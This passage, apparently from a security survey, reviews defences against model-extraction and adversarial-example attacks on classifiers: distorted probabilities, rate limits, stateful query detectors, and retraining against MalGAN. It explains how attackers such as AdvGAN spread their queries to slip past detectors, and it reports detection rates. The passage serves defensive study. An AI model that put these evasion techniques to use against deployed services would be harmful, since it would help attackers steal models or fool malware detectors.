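With ten classes and the tested value of $r = 0.5$, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.25 and a probability of zero becomes 0.08. The top class stays the same, so the accuracy column shows no drop. But a hospital that asks a doctor to review every scan below 90% confidence would now send all of them for review. The formula is also fixed and reversible, so in principle it removes no information, and the results apply only to attackers who use the altered probabilities without reversing it.

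The copies' accuracy is also the wrong measure of protection against adversarial examples. DaST showed that even a very inaccurate copy can be used for effective attacks, so copies with 50% to 60% accuracy might work too. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Returning only the top class, known as a hard label, is a stronger restriction, but attackers can work with it. Hard labels lowered DaST's success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though not against the Azure model. *PRADA* (2018) also found that attacks that copy a model can be effective without probabilities. Hu and Tan used only the labels "benign" and "malware". Xiao and colleagues don't report how AdvGAN performs with hard labels. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies the trade-off between protection and usefulness as a central difficulty. The trade-off is especially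 clear here, because withholding probabilities from attackers also withholds them from users who need to know how certain the classifier is.

### Limiting and watching the queries

A rate limit works best against attacks that need many queries. At 10,000 queries a day, an attacker would need 2,000 days for DFME's 20 million queries and 20 days for the 200,000 used with Stable Diffusion, but Papernot's 800 would use only 8% of one day's allowance. A limit strict enough to stop the smallest attacks would also block many ordinary customers.

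A service can also look for suspicious patterns. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a typical detector stores past queries, converts each new one into a set of features and compares it with those in the store. If $H$ computes the features and $d$ measures their distance, the detector raises an alarm for a query $x$ when

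$$\min_{q \in \text{store}} d(H(x), H(q)) < \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The service then rejects the query or bans the account. Blacklight, a detector that compares short fingerprints of the images, reduced the success of some per-input attacks to 0%. Such attacks are conspicuous because they send hundreds of slightly different versions of one image. Harmless users sometimes do the same. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives the example of successive stills from a security camera.

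AdvGAN spreads its queries over many images. An attacker who trains on 10,000 photographs sends about 10,000 other queries between one version of a photograph and the next. With AdvGAN's CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, two altered versions of a photograph differ by at most 16 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. A detector that keeps a long query history might match them, but one that compares only recent queries would probably miss them. An early detector called Stateful Detection clears its history after each alarm, and *Blacklight* (2020) found that this detector caught only a small proportion of the queries even in per-input attacks.

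Other detectors look at a whole batch of queries instead of searching for near-duplicates of one image. Yang and colleagues tested four detectors on CIFAR-10 against seven data-free attacks, including DaST, MAZE, DFME and the dual students. The table gives the share of batches that each detector flagged, with ranges across the attacks:

| Detector | Attack batches of 50 | Honest batches of 50 | Attack batches of 500 | Honest batches of 500 |
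|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0% | 0% | 13–32% | 34% |
| SEAT | 9–14% | 0.7–0.9% | 54–81% | 6% |
| FDINet | 86–94% | 1.6–1.9% | 95–100% | 2% |
| Model-Guardian | 97–100% | 0.1–0.6% | 98–100% | 0–2% |

PRADA checks whether the distances between queries are distributed unusually. Its developers reported that it detected the model-copying attacks known in 2018, but here it flagged batches of legitimate queries more often than attack batches. SEAT counts pairs of similar images and needed large batches to work. Generators that create images from noise can therefore evade detectors designed for earlier attacks.

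FDINet and Model-Guardian did much better. FDINet checks for distorted internal features, while Model-Guardian checks for traces that generators leave when they enlarge small internal images to full size. Yang and colleagues trained Model-Guardian's detector partly on images from DFME, but it also worked on attacks not included in its training. When it judged images one at a time, it caught about 95% of synthetic images and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones.

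These results may not carry over to AdvGAN, whose queries are real photographs with small changes. Its generator may leave similar traces in the perturbation, but the photograph could hide them. Yang and colleagues did not test altered photographs.

The full defence combines the detector with DPreds and stops answering after 50,000 queries if more than half look malicious. It reduced the accuracy of DFME's copy to 11.8%, close to guessing. Most of this effect comes from the detector and the cut-off, since the copy reached only 15.2% without DPreds but 53.5% with DPreds alone. At DFME's usual settings, 50,000 queries cover only about 28 of its 11,000 training rounds, so a simple cap at that number would probably have stopped it too. An attack that needs only 800 queries would finish long before the cut-off, so only the distorted answers could hinder it.

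Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a service. If a service receives 10,000 legitimate batches and ten attack batches in a day, a detector that flags 2% of the legitimate batches and all of the attacks raises 210 alarms, 200 of them false.

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) reports that VarDetect, which monitors each user separately, either stopped attackers who adapted to it or forced them to send many more innocuous queries. Other research has found that informed attackers can evade some detectors, so detection rates measured against unaware attackers are probably too optimistic.

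### Retraining on captured examples

A defender who has collected altered inputs can add them to the target's training data with the correct labels. Hu and Tan tested this with MalGAN by retraining a random forest on altered malware, and it then caught 100% of the altered programs from both the training and test sets. When they retrained the generator against the new forest, the detection rate fell to 0% within one epoch. They alternated the two steps ten times, with the same result each time.

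The forest could learn a pattern in the old examples, but the generator soon learned to produce a different one. MalGAN can add features in so many combinations that detecting one generator's outputs rules out very few of them. Adversarial training, by contrast, searches for new weaknesses in the current model at every step. Hu and Tan did not test whether adversarial training would have made the forest harder to fool.

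Hu and Tan assume that the vendor releases each new detector publicly and that the attacker obtains a copy. On a private copy, the attacker faces no rate limit and the vendor cannot see the queries. The assumption is realistic for antivirus software that runs on the customer's computer, but not for a detector on the vendor's server. If Hu and Tan used their larger training split, one epoch covered about 108,000 programs ($180{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.75$), each of which needed a label from the detector. At 10,000 queries a day, an epoch would take about 11 days, and a vendor who retrained every week could replace the detector before the attacker finished.

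Other assumptions favour the vendor. In the experiment, the vendor immediately has a large, correctly labelled set of altered malware, but Hu and Tan point out that collecting and labelling real samples takes a long time. The malware can spread in the meantime.

Hu and Tan also don't report how many benign programs the retrained forest flagged. It can't have flagged everything, because the generator quickly found vectors it accepted, but a detector that catches all altered malware is of little use if it also blocks much of its users' legitimate software. They also don't say whether each new forest was also trained on examples from earlier rounds. If it wasn't, the generator could have succeeded by returning to an old pattern. The tests used feature vectors, so they don't show how long an attacker would need to build working malware for each new detector.

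### What a defender should measure

A test of a defence should use an attacker who knows about the defence and trains against the defended target from the start. The main result should be how often the trained generator fools the target by altering new, correctly classified inputs within a stated perturbation budget. The defender should plot this success rate against the total number of queries, including those used for training. A single rate measured after 20 million queries would not show whether the attack was nearly as successful after 800.

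A detector should be judged mainly by how far the attack has got by the first alarm. One that needs 500 queries to recognise an attack may stop Papernot's attack before it finishes, but one that needs 50,000 will not, even if it eventually catches every attacker. The defender also needs to know the number of false alarms per customer, the target's accuracy on ordinary inputs compared with the same architecture undefended, and the error in any probabilities the defence changes. Tests of retraining should compare how long the attacker takes to adapt with how long the vendor takes to collect new examples, and check that each new detector still catches the old examples.

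Adversarial training is the defence that most needs testing against a jointly trained shadow model and generator. Xiao and colleagues attacked hardened networks with examples made against the undefended versions, so they did not test a shadow model that learns from a hardened target's answers. Near-duplicate detectors such as Blacklight also appear untested against AdvGAN's pattern of queries, and rounding appears untested against its updates. Yang and colleagues tested distorted answers and batch detectors against jointly trained generators, but only ones that start from noise. They measured the accuracy of the copies, not how often adversarial examples made with them fooled the target.
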